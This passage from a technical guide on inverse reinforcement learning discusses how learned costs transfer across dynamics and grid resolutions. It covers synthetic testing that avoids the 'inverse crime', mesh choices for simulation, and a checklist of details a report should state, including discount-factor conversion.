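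Experiments with changed dynamics suggest that rewards learned in a single environment often transfer poorly. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured its worst-case loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The training sets contained ten sets of dynamics, which differed from one another either by about the same amount or by varying amounts.

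| Method | Equally different | Varying differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, actively chosen dynamics | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each set of dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying behaviour from one set | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |

The losses are in hundredths of a unit of reward. With demonstrations from one set of dynamics, IRL did worse than copying the behaviour, although better transfer is a common reason for using IRL. Villin and colleagues also prove that if the new dynamics depend on parts of the reward that the training dynamics do not reveal, some of the error can remain however many demonstrations the analyst collects. They tested only small, finite problems and did not vary grid resolution. But changing the grid changes the transition probabilities, so their results are a reason to test a cost on a second grid before relying on it there.

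### A synthetic test

The true cost is unknown for real demonstrations, so the analyst should also run the whole procedure on simulated data. The simulation should not use the grid model that will be fitted. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) discusses this problem in research on scattered waves, where the term means using the same model to generate synthetic data and to interpret it.

Testing the fit on data generated from the grid model can hide the error the grid causes. For the robot's sideways corrections, if the grid model generates the data with θ = 50, the fit returns 50 at any cell width. When continuous corrections with the same θ were rounded to the grid, the fit returned 46 with 0.1 m cells and 20 with 0.5 m cells.

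Wirgin questions whether the inverse crime, testing an inversion method on data generated by the same model it uses, should always be avoided. For a recovered cost, this test is a useful first step because if the fit can't recover the weights that generated the data, the code probably contains an error. The test doesn't show how grid resolution affects the recovered cost.

The main test starts from a known cost defined on continuous space. Plain path counting has no stable limit as cells shrink, so the simulated demonstrator also needs passive dynamics or another reference that doesn't depend on the grid. The analyst simulates the motion with a time step much shorter than the model's, records it at the real sensor's rate and adds realistic measurement noise. The analyst then fits the cost on several coarser grids. Stocking and colleagues' pendulum study kept its data separate from its model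 in this way.

If the simulator needs its own grid, making that grid finer may not be enough. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of imaging the body's interior with electrical currents, recommends simulating data on a much finer mesh that is not a strict refinement of the one used for reconstruction. With a strict refinement, the boundaries of the coarse cells are also boundaries in the simulator, so the edge of a carpet could line up perfectly with both. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026), which estimates how easily fluid passes through a material, uses a finer mesh to generate data for its one-dimensional test, with 1,000 cells compared with 250 for fitting. If the cells in each mesh are equally wide, four fine cells fit exactly into each coarse one, so shifting one of the meshes would make the test stricter.

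The simulated sample must be large enough to reveal the grid's effect. For example, detecting the error of 4 with 0.1 m cells takes around 5,000 corrections, which reduce the standard error of θ to 1. The analyst should then repeat the test with the real study's number of demonstrations to see whether the grid or the sample size limits accuracy.

### What a report should state

Readers can reuse a recovered weight only if they know what one unit of it applies to. For example, the taxi study's penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment means little unless readers know how the roads were divided into segments. A report should give the following details.

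| Detail | Why it matters for reuse |
|---|---|
| Cell size in each dimension, bounds and grid origin | They determine the available paths and how features line up with cells |
| Allowed moves and the rule for the next state | They affect path counts, distances and the smallest cost for which Z is finite |
| Time step Δt, and any step limit or discount factor | All three need converting when the time step changes |
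| Whether the cost is per step, per unit length or per unit time | It determines how to rescale the weights |
| Path or causal entropy, and its weight | They affect the treatment of chance and the scale of the cost |
| Reference distribution, including plain counting | The cost describes departures from it |
| Proposal distribution, number of samples and effective sample size | They show whether Z was estimated reliably, and an unweighted fit uses the proposal as its reference |
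| Normalisation and undetermined combinations of weights | They identify differences between costs that have no effect on behaviour |
| Weights and converted likelihoods from at least three grids | They show how much the result depends on resolution |

The discount factor depends on the length of the time step, which is easy to overlook. A factor of 0.9 per one-second step is equivalent to 0.9^0.1 = 0.9895 per step of 0.1 s. Keeping 0.9 after shortening the step would make the modelled agent discount the future ten times as fast, and the refitted cost would change even if the grid had no effect.
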